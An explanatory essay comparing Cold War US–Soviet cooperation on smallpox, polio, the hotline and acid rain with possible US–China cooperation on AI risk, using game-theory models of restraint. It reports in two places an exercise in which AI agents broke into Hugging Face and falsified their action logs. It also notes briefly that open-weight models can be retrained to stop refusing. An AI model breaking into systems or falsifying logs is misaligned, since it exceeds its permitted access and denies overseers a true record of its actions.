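# Cold War cooperation on shared dangers and US–China cooperation on AI risk: where the comparison holds and where it fails

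## What is being compared, and why do people compare it?

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1940s until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The two governments armed against each other, backed opposite sides in other countries' wars and competed for influence across the developing world. They also worked together, on and off, against shared dangers, meaning threats that would hurt both rivals and that neither could fully prevent alone. These included polio, smallpox, polluted air and accidental nuclear war. The United States and China are now rivals in artificial intelligence (AI), and people who want them to cooperate on its risks often cite the American–Soviet record as evidence that they can.

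### The Cold War record

Six cases give an idea of the range. The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, ran the smallpox campaign.

| Danger | Year | What the United States did | What the Soviet Union did | Who controlled the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 1956–59 | Albert Sabin brought virus strains for an oral vaccine from his laboratory in Cincinnati | Virologists tested the vaccine on 10 million children; factories mass-produced it | A hospital laboratory held the strains; the Soviet state held the factories |
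| Smallpox | 1958–79 | Spent $32 million and sent more than 100 technical staff, mostly after 1967 | Proposed the campaign; gave about 1.4 billion doses of vaccine | Governments, working through the WHO |
| Nuclear war by accident or miscalculation | 1963 | Ran the Washington end of a direct line (the "hotline") | Ran the Moscow end | The two governments |
| Pollution and disease | 1972 | Signed agreements on joint work in environmental protection, medicine and public health | Signed the same agreements | Government agencies and research institutes |
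| Air pollution that crosses borders | 1979 | Signed a convention with Canada and European states to share data and try to cut pollution | Signed the same convention | Governments set the rules; private firms owned many Western plants |
| Nuclear accidents | 1986 | Signed conventions on early warning and emergency help | Signed both, five months after the Chernobyl reactor accident | The Soviet state ran its reactors; the US government licensed its utilities |

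The polio work began with one scientist, but it needed governments. *Global Vaccinations* describes back-channel diplomacy between the State Department and its Soviet counterpart, which let Sabin take his strains to the Soviet Union. He worked there with Mikhail Chumakov and other virologists. According to *Vaccine Diplomacy*, the trials eventually included 100 million people under the age of 20.

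The smallpox campaign, probably the most admired case, started badly. *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that a Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed the campaign in 1958 and offered 25 million doses of vaccine a year. The Americans saw it as a Soviet initiative that would compete with the malaria campaign they favoured, and they gave it little support until they changed their minds in the mid-1960s. The size of the Soviet contribution is uncertain. CSIS puts it at 1.4 billion doses between 1958 and 1979, while Haynes and Li, in *The US cooperated with the Soviets on smallpox*, quote a health scholar who gives 450 million. The smaller figure comes without dates and may cover only part of the campaign.

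The hotline was a far smaller undertaking. Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step forward", meant to reduce the risk of war by accident or miscalculation. Each government agreed to look after the link on its own territory and to pass messages promptly to its head of government (*Memorandum of Understanding*, 1963, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists).

### What "AI risk" covers

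Writers use "AI risk" for anything from a biased hiring program to human extinction, and rival governments have little to discuss about much of that range. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, sorts the dangers by whether the damage crosses a border. A model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon is a problem for every country, unlike a self-driving car that malfunctions in Shenzhen. Four kinds of danger meet this criterion.

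Accidents with autonomous systems have already happened. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through many steps without a person directing each one. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents running on models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified the logs of their actions. An accident like this could do damage far from the people who started the agents, including in other countries.

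Misuse by third parties means that someone other than the two governments, such as a terrorist group, uses AI to cause harm. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan (2026), who was national security adviser to President Biden, lists cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and novel bioweapons among the possibilities. He also lists the danger of losing human control, in which a powerful system might pursue aims other than those its makers intended. People can end an ordinary accident by shutting the system down, but they can no longer do so if they lose control of it.

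Military escalation is the danger closest to the Cold War ones. When armed forces use AI to find targets or advise commanders, people have less time to decide, and a faulty output could help start or widen a war that neither government wanted. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that Beijing named "strategic miscalculation" as a risk of military AI in a 2021 official paper.

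The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing groups the risks differently. It suggests that the two governments organize their talks around the categories of the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunction of advanced systems, and systemic risks. Accidents and loss of control would both count as malfunctions, and military escalation would have no category of its own.

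The most serious of these worries mostly concern frontier models. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary now. Some researchers include danger in the definition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), for example, describes frontier AI as models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The first definition is better for comparing the two periods because people disagree about how dangerous the models are.

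Sullivan calls the United States and China "the world's only AI superpowers", but their strengths differ. The Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) describes American companies pushing the frontier with the most advanced chips and a fast-growing stock of data centres, while China seeks wide adoption of cheaper models that are open for others to use. Many of these are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run their trained parameters. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, reports that Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many companies' models, rose from a small minority in February 2026 to a majority in September. One marketplace's traffic is weak evidence of whose best model is more capable, and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official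 quoted by VOA, thinks the United States is ahead, with China close enough to believe it can catch up. If either country stayed out of an agreement, no third country could make up for its absence.

### Who draws the comparison, and what they infer

Castro, vice-president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington, starts from joint work by American and Soviet laboratories on reactor safety and the security of nuclear material. He argues that "when the safety risks affect everyone, preventing accidents is in everyone's interest", and concludes that American and Chinese researchers should keep shared records of AI incidents and hold joint red-team exercises, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. But the best-known laboratory work on securing nuclear material began in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, so it is weaker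 evidence about cooperation between active rivals than he supposes.

*Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?*, Anthony De Luca-Baratta's essay in The National Interest, begins instead with the easing of tension in the 1970s. In 1972 the two superpowers signed treaties on nuclear arms and helped to set up a shared research centre, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), even though American forces were fighting Soviet-aligned North Vietnam. De Luca-Baratta sees in this "a pool of shared interests amid an ocean of differences". He infers that the United States and China could jointly fund an International AI Safety Institute. He argues that spying never became a major problem at IIASA because it did no secret research, and that most research on making AI systems follow their makers' intentions is already public.

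Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations interviewed by The Wire China, thinks American export controls on AI chips have failed and wants an agreement on AI safety like those the superpowers reached on nuclear weapons. Others draw on a single example of Cold War cooperation. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites cooperation on permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, as a case of making a competitor safer for one's own sake. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked on methods for checking compliance with nuclear agreements.

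Arguments from Cold War cooperation often confuse two claims. The first is that rivals can cooperate. One genuine case is enough to establish this, and the smallpox campaign is one. The second is that a particular Cold War arrangement, or cooperation in general, is likely to work between the United States and China on AI. Past successes alone can't establish this, however many there are. Haynes and Li show how easily people move from the first claim to the second. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they argued that if the superpowers could cooperate at the height of the Cold War, the United States and China could cooperate on distributing vaccines. Perhaps they could have, but each country distributed its vaccines separately, even though vaccine distribution is much closer to the smallpox campaign than AI is.

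Opponents of a deal cite the same history to argue against one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, contrasts China with the Soviet Union. "We don't have trust and we can't verify", he said in September 2026, according to the Associated Press. Sullivan takes a middle position. He sees "some merit" in the parallel with arms control because superpowers have managed dangerous technology before, but gives five reasons why AI will be harder to manage.

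People also disagree about which part of the Cold War to look at. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warnings of serious AI incidents. Lonergan compares it to confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps rivals take to become less opaque to each other, and does not consider it arms control. Yang thinks even the Cold War hotline is the wrong model for most AI risk because AI, unlike nuclear arsenals, is not limited to a handful of states or kept in known places under a chain of command. He would rather treat AI risk like a pathogen.

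### How scholars use the nuclear comparison

Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, has surveyed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, and sorted them by the problem they address. Some study the early years of nuclear technology, when scientists foresaw a bomb and a few tried to prevent it. Others study strategy between rival powers, international institutions such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, or domestic safety rules.

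The writers Hatz surveys know that the two technologies differ. They note that AI is software and hard to detect, that it changes quickly, that private companies lead its development, and that nothing has yet produced the kind of agreement about danger that followed Hiroshima. Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can still be useful, because many of these writers want something other than a policy to copy. They borrow concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapt nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a standoff in which each power could sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI. They also look for warnings in failures such as the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. It failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and one work Hatz reviews concludes that rivals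 will not see a similar plan for AI as fair. Finally, they point out that statesmen once seriously discussed international control, to get a hearing for ambitious proposals now.

This is a good defence of reading nuclear history, but it does not justify every argument based on that history. Hatz says that transferring a policy directly requires close similarity, and De Luca-Baratta proposes roughly that kind of transfer when he models an AI institute on IIASA. Her survey includes only works that make recommendations from nuclear history, so it cannot show how many scholars reject the comparison outright. It also leaves out the vaccine and pollution cases.

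### How to test the analogy

People who argue from analogy infer that a new case will probably turn out like an old one because the two share certain features. The inference is sound only if those features produced the old result. That some smallpox vaccinators travelled by donkey, for example, has no bearing on whether AI diplomacy will succeed. The comparison therefore depends on which features made the Cold War cooperation work and whether US–China cooperation on AI risk has them too. Each missing feature is a disanalogy, meaning a difference between two cases that weakens an inference from one to the other.

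CSIS attributes US–Soviet cooperation on smallpox to three things: the WHO brought the parties together, eradication served each superpower's own interests, and health experts could work in relative independence from politics. The WHO may have been necessary, as CSIS believes, but the campaign's slow start shows that it was not sufficient. The WHO was involved from the beginning and the Soviet Union had offered vaccine since 1958, yet the programme had very little money and almost no staff until the United States decided that eradication served its interests too. President Johnson wanted to improve America's image during the Vietnam War, and the government was spending $15–20 million a year on keeping smallpox out of the United States.

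The malaria campaign had WHO support and American funding but failed, largely because mosquitoes carry the disease, whereas smallpox spreads only between people and causes a visible rash. The type of hazard therefore also belongs on the list of features, although CSIS does not include it among its three factors.

For AI, the corresponding questions are whether both governments would accept some body as a go-between, what each would gain, whether experts could work together while their governments quarrel, and whether joint work can reduce this kind of danger. The answers will not be conclusive. Hatz passes on two cautions from the work she reviews: nobody can rerun history to see what would have happened otherwise, and the early nuclear age is a single case. A disanalogy removes a reason to expect success, but it does not prove that cooperation will fail, since something else may make up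 for the missing feature.

These are the differences that could matter most:

- Smallpox was an external hazard in the campaign against it, a danger that neither rival wanted or gained from. Limits on AI may require mutual restraint, in which each rival gives up something it values on condition that the other does too.
- Vaccinators could attack the smallpox virus without giving up anything useful, while the dangers of an AI model may come from the same abilities as its benefits.
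- Research that makes AI safer may also make it more capable, and so help the rival who receives it.
- Governments controlled most of the means in the Cold War cases. Private companies build the frontier models, at least in the United States.
- Everyone could see what smallpox did to people. Experts dispute how large the harms from AI will be, and when they will come.
- Inspectors can count missiles, but it is much less clear how either government could check what the other is doing with AI.
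- American and Soviet scientists kept up contacts that their governments could draw on, and the ties between American and Chinese AI researchers may not work in the same way.

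## Is fighting a common hazard the same problem as restraining each other?

The Soviet Union used money and factory time to supply vaccine to the smallpox campaign, but this did not weaken it against the United States, and would not have done so even if the Americans had sent nothing. Agreements to limit missiles were riskier. Each government gave up weapons it wanted, and if one cheated, the one that complied was worse off than if it had never signed. Both kinds of agreement dealt with a shared danger, and people who cite the Cold War to argue for AI cooperation tend to cite them together.

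### Joint action and mutual restraint

Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, gives two reasons why self-interested states with no government above them would agree to decide things jointly. In a dilemma of common interests, each state does what is best for itself, and the result is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. In the 1930s, for example, countries would have been richer if all of them had traded freely, but any one of them could do better for a while by shutting out imports. When they all did so, trade collapsed. In a dilemma of common aversions, the states have no single favourite result, but they all want to avoid at least one that they could stumble into. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road, for example, both want to avoid a crash, and it hardly matters whether they keep left or right, provided they both do the same.

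The remedies differ too. A rule about which side of the road to drive on enforces itself, because a driver who breaks it immediately endangers himself. Stein calls this kind of remedy coordination. When each country can gain by cheating, as in a free-trade agreement, Stein calls the remedy collaboration. It is more demanding because the parties have to define cheating and be able to detect it.

Washington and Beijing are both averse to an AI catastrophe, but that alone doesn't make their problem a dilemma of "common aversions" like that of the two drivers. However much both sides fear the bad result, the kind of dilemma depends on whether each would gain by leaving the restraint to the other. Stein (1990), in *Why Nations Cooperate*, makes a similar point about overgrazed common land. A ruined pasture is not each herder's worst outcome, because each would rather help ruin it than hold back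 while the others ruin it anyway. The pasture is therefore a dilemma of common interests, and somebody has to police it. Stein puts the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, in the same class, although later in the book he challenges this standard view of arms races.

Disease control doesn't fit neatly into either of Stein's dilemmas. It fits better in the economist Scott Barrett's classification of global public goods, which are benefits that reach every country, including those that contributed nothing. His *Why cooperate?* sorts these goods by whose contribution matters. Deflecting an asteroid takes a "single best effort", because one capable state could do it on behalf of everyone. Slowing climate change depends on all countries' combined efforts. Other goods depend on the "weakest link", the state that contributes least. Smallpox eradication was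 one of these, because a single country where the virus still circulated could reinfect the rest.

Barrett treats mutual restraint separately, as "agreeing what states ought not to do". Like eradication, restraint often needs every important state to take part, but the incentives are opposite. No country wanted to be the exception in the smallpox campaign, since its own people would have kept dying of smallpox. The campaign was difficult because some countries couldn't afford to do their part and others were slow to pay for them. Each party to an arms treaty, however, would like to be the exception if it could get away with it.

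The Cold War cases other than nuclear weapons don't all resemble smallpox, either. A country that burns cheap coal in its power stations gets cheap electricity, while the wind carries much of the pollution to its neighbours. The 1979 air pollution convention was therefore closer to mutual restraint. Its signatories had an easier task than arms negotiators, partly because a country can't use cheap electricity to threaten its neighbours. The hotline was closer to the rule of the road, because both governments wanted their messages to get through in a crisis and neither stood to gain from a broken link.

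Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, argues that states find it fairly easy to coordinate but struggle to enforce agreements to cooperate. He is writing about the environment, where rivals seldom fear losing a war because the other side broke a promise. Enforcement is unlikely to be any easier between military rivals.

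### A game of restraint

A simple model shows when two rivals can hold back together. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race to build a dangerous kind of AI or hold back. A state that races alone gains an advantage worth V, and its rival loses V. If both race, the advantages cancel out. Each side would lose D in a catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe is p₀ if both hold back, p₁ if one races and p₂ if both race.

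Take a state whose rival is holding back. If it holds back too, it can expect −p₀D. If it races, it can expect V − p₁D. Holding back is the better reply when

−p₀D > V − p₁D, or (p₁ − p₀)D > V.

The left side of the second inequality is the extra expected damage that a lone racer causes itself, and the right side is the prize for racing alone. If the rival is already racing, holding back brings −V − p₁D and racing brings −p₂D, so holding back is better only when (p₂ − p₁)D > V.

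Now set D at 100 and V at 10, and compare two sets of probabilities.

| What a state does | Its payoff when p₀, p₁, p₂ = 0.02, 0.07, 0.12 | Its payoff when p₀, p₁, p₂ = 0.02, 0.17, 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| Races while the rival holds back | 3 | −7 |
| Holds back while the rival holds back | −2 | −2 |
| Races while the rival races | −12 | −22 |
| Holds back while the rival races | −17 | −27 |

With the lower probabilities, a lone racer adds 5 to its own expected damage and wins 10. Each side does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (3 against −2) or races (−12 against −17). Both therefore race and get −12, although they would each have got −2 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. It is also Stein's main example of a dilemma of common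 interests.

With the higher probabilities, a lone racer adds 15 to its expected damage and gains only 10, so it does worse by racing than by holding back when its rival holds back (−7 rather than −2). If its rival races, however, it does worse by holding back than by racing (−27 rather than −22). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, though each could catch a hare alone. In a stag hunt, each side does best by matching what the other does, so mutual restraint is stable provided that each trusts the other to hold back. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

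Stein, who calls the stag hunt an assurance game, thinks that players who know each other's preferences will cooperate without a binding agreement. At most, they may want the kind of reassurance that extradition treaties provide. This seems too optimistic for military rivals. Stein himself notes that players who try only to avoid their worst outcome will not cooperate. The worst outcome in this game is to hold back while the other side does not, and defence planners are employed to worry about outcomes like that. Beijing also can't be sure what Washington prefers. Still, diplomacy has a much easier task in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. The parties to a stag hunt need evidence of each other's intentions, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would cheat even if it were certain of the other's good faith.

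Other probabilities give other games. If they are 0.02 with no racers, 0.07 with one and 0.27 with two, the first racer adds little to the danger but the second adds a lot. Each state then wants to race only if its rival holds back. This is the game of chicken, in which each player has an incentive to commit to racing first, hoping the other will give way. Stein counts chicken among the dilemmas of common aversions, where players need only coordinate, which here means that one of them accepts second place. But they can also both settle for their second-best result by holding back, and then they need assurances against cheating. If the probabilities are 0.02, 0.17 and 0.37, each state should hold back whatever its rival does, so states that judge the danger correctly need no agreement.

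The condition depends on how much racing adds to the risk, not on how large the risk is. Suppose the probabilities of catastrophe with zero, one and two racers are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. Catastrophe is now far more likely than in any earlier example except the last, which comes close if both race. But the game is again a prisoner's dilemma, because each racer still adds only 5 to the expected damage. A government can therefore be very frightened of AI and still have a reason to race. The United States and China do share an interest in human survival, as *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) observes at the start of its case for a deal, but that interest is present in every version of this game, including those in which both race. To change its behaviour, a government has to believe that its own racing makes catastrophe noticeably more likely.

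Could the rivals escape the prisoner's dilemma by playing it many times? Barrett (1999) observes that in a single round, with no authority over the players, the common good is lost. Repetition gives each side a way to punish the other. Suppose that each would answer one betrayal by racing in every later round. With the first set of payoffs, holding back then becomes worthwhile as long as the chance of another round is at least one in three. (The general condition is that this chance must be at least the gain from one betrayal, here 5, divided by the gap between racing alone and racing together, here 15.)

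Stein doubts that states often meet the conditions under which repetition leads to cooperation. The game must have no foreseeable end, but states can disappear, and the stakes are often so high that nobody wants to risk being exploited. AI may be a particularly bad case, because a government has no reason to fear punishment in later rounds if it believes that the first country to build some very powerful system will have won for good. Arms control between the superpowers had many rounds, and it helped that neither could expect to disarm the other in a single strike. Repetition also works only if each side can tell when the other has cheated.

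The model leaves out a good deal by assuming that both states face the same prize and the same losses, that each can command its own companies, and that they agree about the probabilities, though in practice they may not. It is useful because it shows that two governments can have the same fear and face quite different problems.

### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

The game so far assumes that each state cares only about its own payoff. The political scientist Joseph Grieco thinks theories like Stein's are wrong to assume this. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) defends realism, the view that states must look after their own survival because nobody else will. On this view, a partner may later become an enemy, so a state has to consider both whether it gains from a deal and how much it gains compared with its rival, which is called its relative gain.

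Grieco expresses the idea in a formula. With the letters changed to avoid confusion with the game above, it is

U = G − k(R − G),

where U is the value of a deal to a state, G is the state's own gain, R is its rival's gain and k is the weight the state puts on the gap between them. Suppose that the leader in AI and its closest follower share some piece of work. If each gains 10, there is no gap and the deal is worth 10 to both of them, whatever k is. Now suppose that the leader gains 4 and the follower gains 10, which is plausible if the leader knew most of it already. At k = 1 the deal is worth 4 − 6 = −2 to the leader, who will refuse it even though it would have profited. At k = 0.5 the deal is worth 4 − 3 = 1, and the leader will accept.

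Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, points out that the formula allows more cooperation than the theory it was meant to express. Grieco writes that a state will turn down, leave or sharply limit a cooperative arrangement if its partners gain more. But if a deal brings a state 25 and its partner 60, then at k = 0.7 the deal is worth 0.5 to the state, so under the formula it should accept. Lieshout treats this as a fault in the formula. It could just as well be a fault in the sweeping version of the theory, because governments do sign lopsided deals.

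Lieshout's other objection is more important for AI. He argues that a state should measure its gains against what would happen without the deal. If the alternative is certain destruction by a common enemy, a state will join an alliance that benefits its ally far more than itself. An American negotiator who believed that catastrophe was likely without an agreement would have little reason to walk out just because China stood to gain more from avoiding it.

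Relative gains also change the restraint game. A state that races alone ends up V better off and leaves its rival V worse off, which opens a gap of 2V. Grieco's formula adds k times that gap to the attraction of racing. The condition for holding back when the rival does so becomes

(p₁ − p₀)D > (1 + 2k)V.

In the stag hunt above, the left side is 15 and V is 10, so restraint stops being stable once k passes 0.25. The leader was still willing to accept 4 against 10 at twice that weight. A fairly mild concern about relative position can therefore turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. However, if V already includes the military value of a lead, including it in k as well would count it twice.

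In 1991 the political scientist Duncan Snidal showed that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation most when there are only two states. It matters less as more competitors join, since a state that refuses a good deal with one rival may then fall behind all the others. The United States and China are close to the two-state case, at least at the frontier of AI. Snidal also found that the concern has much less effect on states that would not otherwise be in a prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt above is more fragile than this finding suggests, because its margin for restraint is thin and the other side loses whatever the lone racer wins.

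Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argues that a state's concern about a gap in gains depends on its circumstances and is not a fixed preference. A state has to care about the gap if the other side can use its larger gains against it. If using force would do the attacker more harm than good, a gap does little harm and cooperation becomes easier. The weight k can therefore differ between subjects, even if two governments distrust each other equally on all of them. For example, protecting Soviet children from polio did not threaten Americans, whereas a laboratory that had learned in a joint project how to get better cyberattacks out of a model would be a threat to its former partners.

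### What kind of problem is each AI proposal?

Proposals for "AI cooperation" have little in common besides the technology. Disease control is the right precedent for some and arms control for others.

| Proposal | Kind of problem | What a state could gain by not doing its part | Closest Cold War precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings of incidents | Mostly coordination | It hides its own accidents and weaknesses | The hotline; the 1986 nuclear accident conventions |
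| Defence against misuse by third parties | Mostly an external hazard | Little, unless it has to restrict its own products | Smallpox eradication |
| Shared testing methods | Joint research with uneven gains | It keeps useful techniques to itself | The polio vaccine trials, for harmless methods only |
| Limits on training or deployment | Mutual restraint | A lead over its rival | SALT and later arms treaties |

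Incident warnings begin as a coordination problem. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* proposes that countries agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be to require a report, and who should receive which information. Each government may prefer its own definition, but using one that no other government recognizes mainly makes its own warnings harder to understand. Once governments share a definition, they should therefore have little reason to abandon it.

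Sending the warnings is harder. A government has good reason to tell its rival that a strange cyberattack came from a runaway program and not from its army, when silence might bring retaliation. But it may prefer to say nothing about an accident that is merely embarrassing or would reveal a weakness. The Soviet government said nothing publicly about Chernobyl for more than two days. An incident channel can therefore be useful in a crisis, as the hotline was, and still carry very little news about ordinary failures.

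Defence against third parties is the form of AI cooperation most like disease control. Brundage and Werner point out that as the two superpowers advance the technology, others can more easily reproduce what they have built. Neither government gains if a terrorist group uses a copied model to make a bioweapon. Because the group can work from whichever country watches it least, protection is a weakest-link good. Governments that distrust each other already cooperate against third parties. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* cites American and Chinese agreements to act together against money laundering through cryptocurrency.

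The comparison with smallpox fails where defence requires a country to restrict what its own developers release. Neither country gives up an advantage by watching for suspicious orders of genetic material, but China would give one up by withholding an open-weight model that criminals might misuse, because Chinese developers have gained many of their users through such models. If American companies then took those users, Chinese officials would see the restriction as a concession to a competitor. Negotiators would do well to handle surveillance and release rules separately, because a dispute over release rules could prevent an agreement on surveillance.

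Sharing testing methods could be nearly harmless or very sensitive, depending on what the tests measure. A shared test for false or biased statements gives a rival little it could use as a weapon. A test of a model's most dangerous capabilities is more sensitive, because testers have to draw out the model's best performance, and the techniques for doing so may also make the model more capable. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" made it markedly better at many tasks. Largely for such reasons, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al.) judges joint work on evaluations to be harder than joint work on protocols, although it doesn't advise against joint evaluations. Grieco's numbers apply most directly here, since the leader may gain 4 from a joint test and the follower 10. Powell's argument implies that whether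 the leader should mind depends on what the follower could do with the difference.

Limits on training or deployment are a form of mutual restraint, so arms control is the right precedent. If each government would rather race no matter what the other does, an agreement needs a clear definition of cheating and some way to detect it. Brundage and Werner expect that the two countries would have to verify such commitments, probably by tracking the use of computing power. If the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back, less may be enough. A public halt by one side, or open evidence that its scientists fear the same thing, might persuade the other that restraint is safe. The smallpox campaign's success is no evidence either way, because no country had to trust a rival to give up an advantage.

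Even restraint can be easy when there is little to give up. In November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Few governments see much advantage in letting a program launch their missiles, so neither side gave up much, which probably helps explain why they could agree without inspections. An agreement not to train a more capable frontier model would require each side to give up something it badly wants.

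## Does it matter that AI risk has no germ or pollutant to isolate?

A limit on frontier models would require each government to give up something useful along with something dangerous. The smallpox campaign did not face this problem because smallpox was a separable hazard, meaning a danger that people can identify, measure and attack without losing the benefits that come with it. Smallpox seemed to have no benefits at all, except to the Soviet military, which saw it as a potential weapon.

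### What made smallpox a good target

Few diseases can be eradicated. According to CSIS, doctors everywhere must be able to recognize the disease, people must catch it only from other people, and a vaccine or something else must be able to stop it. Since the smallpox campaign ended, an international task force has assessed more than 90 diseases and found only seven candidates for eradication. Of seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, only the one against smallpox has succeeded so far.

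The variola virus, which causes smallpox, had no animal reservoir, so other species could not reinfect people once they were free of it. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* adds that the virus could not lie dormant in the body. Because the rash was visible, vaccinators could isolate patients, trace their contacts and vaccinate those people first. The rash also gave the campaign a unit of measurement, the individual case, which American and Soviet doctors could count in the same way.

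The remedy was just as easy to check. A single dose gave long-lasting protection, and even untrained workers could tell from the mark it left on the skin that it had worked. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the WHO's official history of the campaign, records that earlier vaccinations had often failed in warm climates. A freeze-dried vaccine that kept for a month replaced the liquid one.

The Soviet Union supplied more than 80 percent of the donated smallpox vaccine, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Preventing Disease*. *40 Years without Smallpox* (Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, 2017) puts the Soviet total at over 1.5 billion doses, sent to 45 countries over 20 years, which is close to the CSIS figure of 1.4 billion. A Moscow laboratory also taught foreign specialists to make the vaccine. Some Soviet batches did not work, and Donald Henderson, the American who ran the WHO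 programme, settled the matter quietly with his Soviet counterparts.

Besides its $32 million and its technical staff, the United States provided almost all the outside help for western and central Africa, where 20 countries were free of smallpox by 1970. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the official history, puts international aid from all sources at about $98 million between 1967 and 1979. This was twice the forecast and still barely enough. Even an ideal target like smallpox doesn't guarantee funding. In February 1976, when the only known smallpox was in Ethiopia, Henderson wrote that he could not fund the work there beyond April or May.

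It did help that countries could stop paying for vaccination once smallpox was eradicated. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared the world free of the disease in May 1980.

### How Europe measured acid rain

Air pollution is harder to separate from the benefits of the activity that causes it, because burning coal produces both sulphur dioxide and electricity. It is also harder to trace. Sulphur dioxide turns to acid in the atmosphere and falls as rain, and you can't tell from the dead fish in a Norwegian lake whose chimneys it came from.

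The European monitoring programme for air pollution, known as EMEP, began work in 1977 to find out where each country's sulphur came down. Governments reported their emissions, and stations across Europe measured sulphur in air and rain by common methods. Centres in Oslo and Moscow then used weather records to calculate where the emissions had landed, and scientists checked the results against the stations' readings.

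The result was a table with the countries that emitted sulphur along one side and the countries that received it along the other. If Eᵢ is what country i emits and aᵢⱼ is the share of it that lands in country j, then country j receives

Dⱼ = a₁ⱼE₁ + a₂ⱼE₂ + … + aₙⱼEₙ.

Suppose country A emits 400,000 tonnes of sulphur a year and 20 percent of it falls on country B, while B emits 100,000 tonnes and 10 percent falls on A. A sends B 80,000 tonnes and receives 10,000 from B. If A cuts its emissions by 30 percent, B receives 24,000 tonnes less. B's negotiators therefore know what A's promise is worth to them before they offer anything in return.

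In 1985 a group of European states and Canada agreed to cut either their sulphur emissions or the amount that crossed their borders by at least 30 percent from 1980 levels by 1993. The second option suited the Soviet Union, which could meet the target by cleaning up plants near its western border. Britain and the United States refused to sign, so good measurements alone could not make a government pay for cuts. But any government willing to pay could buy low-sulphur coal or fit equipment that removed sulphur from the smoke. Sulphur was therefore a separable hazard, because a country could reduce it and still generate the electricity everybody wanted.

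### How AI compares

No part of an AI model corresponds to the virus or the sulphur. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software helps the hospital's engineers repair it and helps an extortionist break in. Both use the same ability, so removing it would take away the benefit along with the harm.

Developers have something like smoke-cleaning equipment. They train models to refuse dangerous requests and run filters that block some of what gets through. These measures can prevent much of the harm while keeping most of a model's usefulness, but they depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing, and nobody can recall the copies. In this way AI is closer to monkeypox (now called mpox) than to smallpox. Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov warn that if monkeypox evolved to spread well between people, it would be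 much harder to eradicate, because African rodents carry it.

AI failures are also harder to recognize. The agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified their logs, and a victim who sees only the intrusion may not know whether a person or a program was behind it. AI also changes faster than smallpox did. Scientists found that the genomes of smallpox strains from India in 1967 and Bangladesh in 1975 were very similar. Developers release new frontier models every few months, and a safeguard that worked on the last model may fail on the next.

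AI's closest equivalent to a tonne of sulphur is the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Computation can be counted, but it measures what went into a model, and a later model may be able to do the same damage after much less training. An EMEP for AI would need a table of how much danger passes in each direction between the United States and China, and nobody yet knows how to work out any of the figures.

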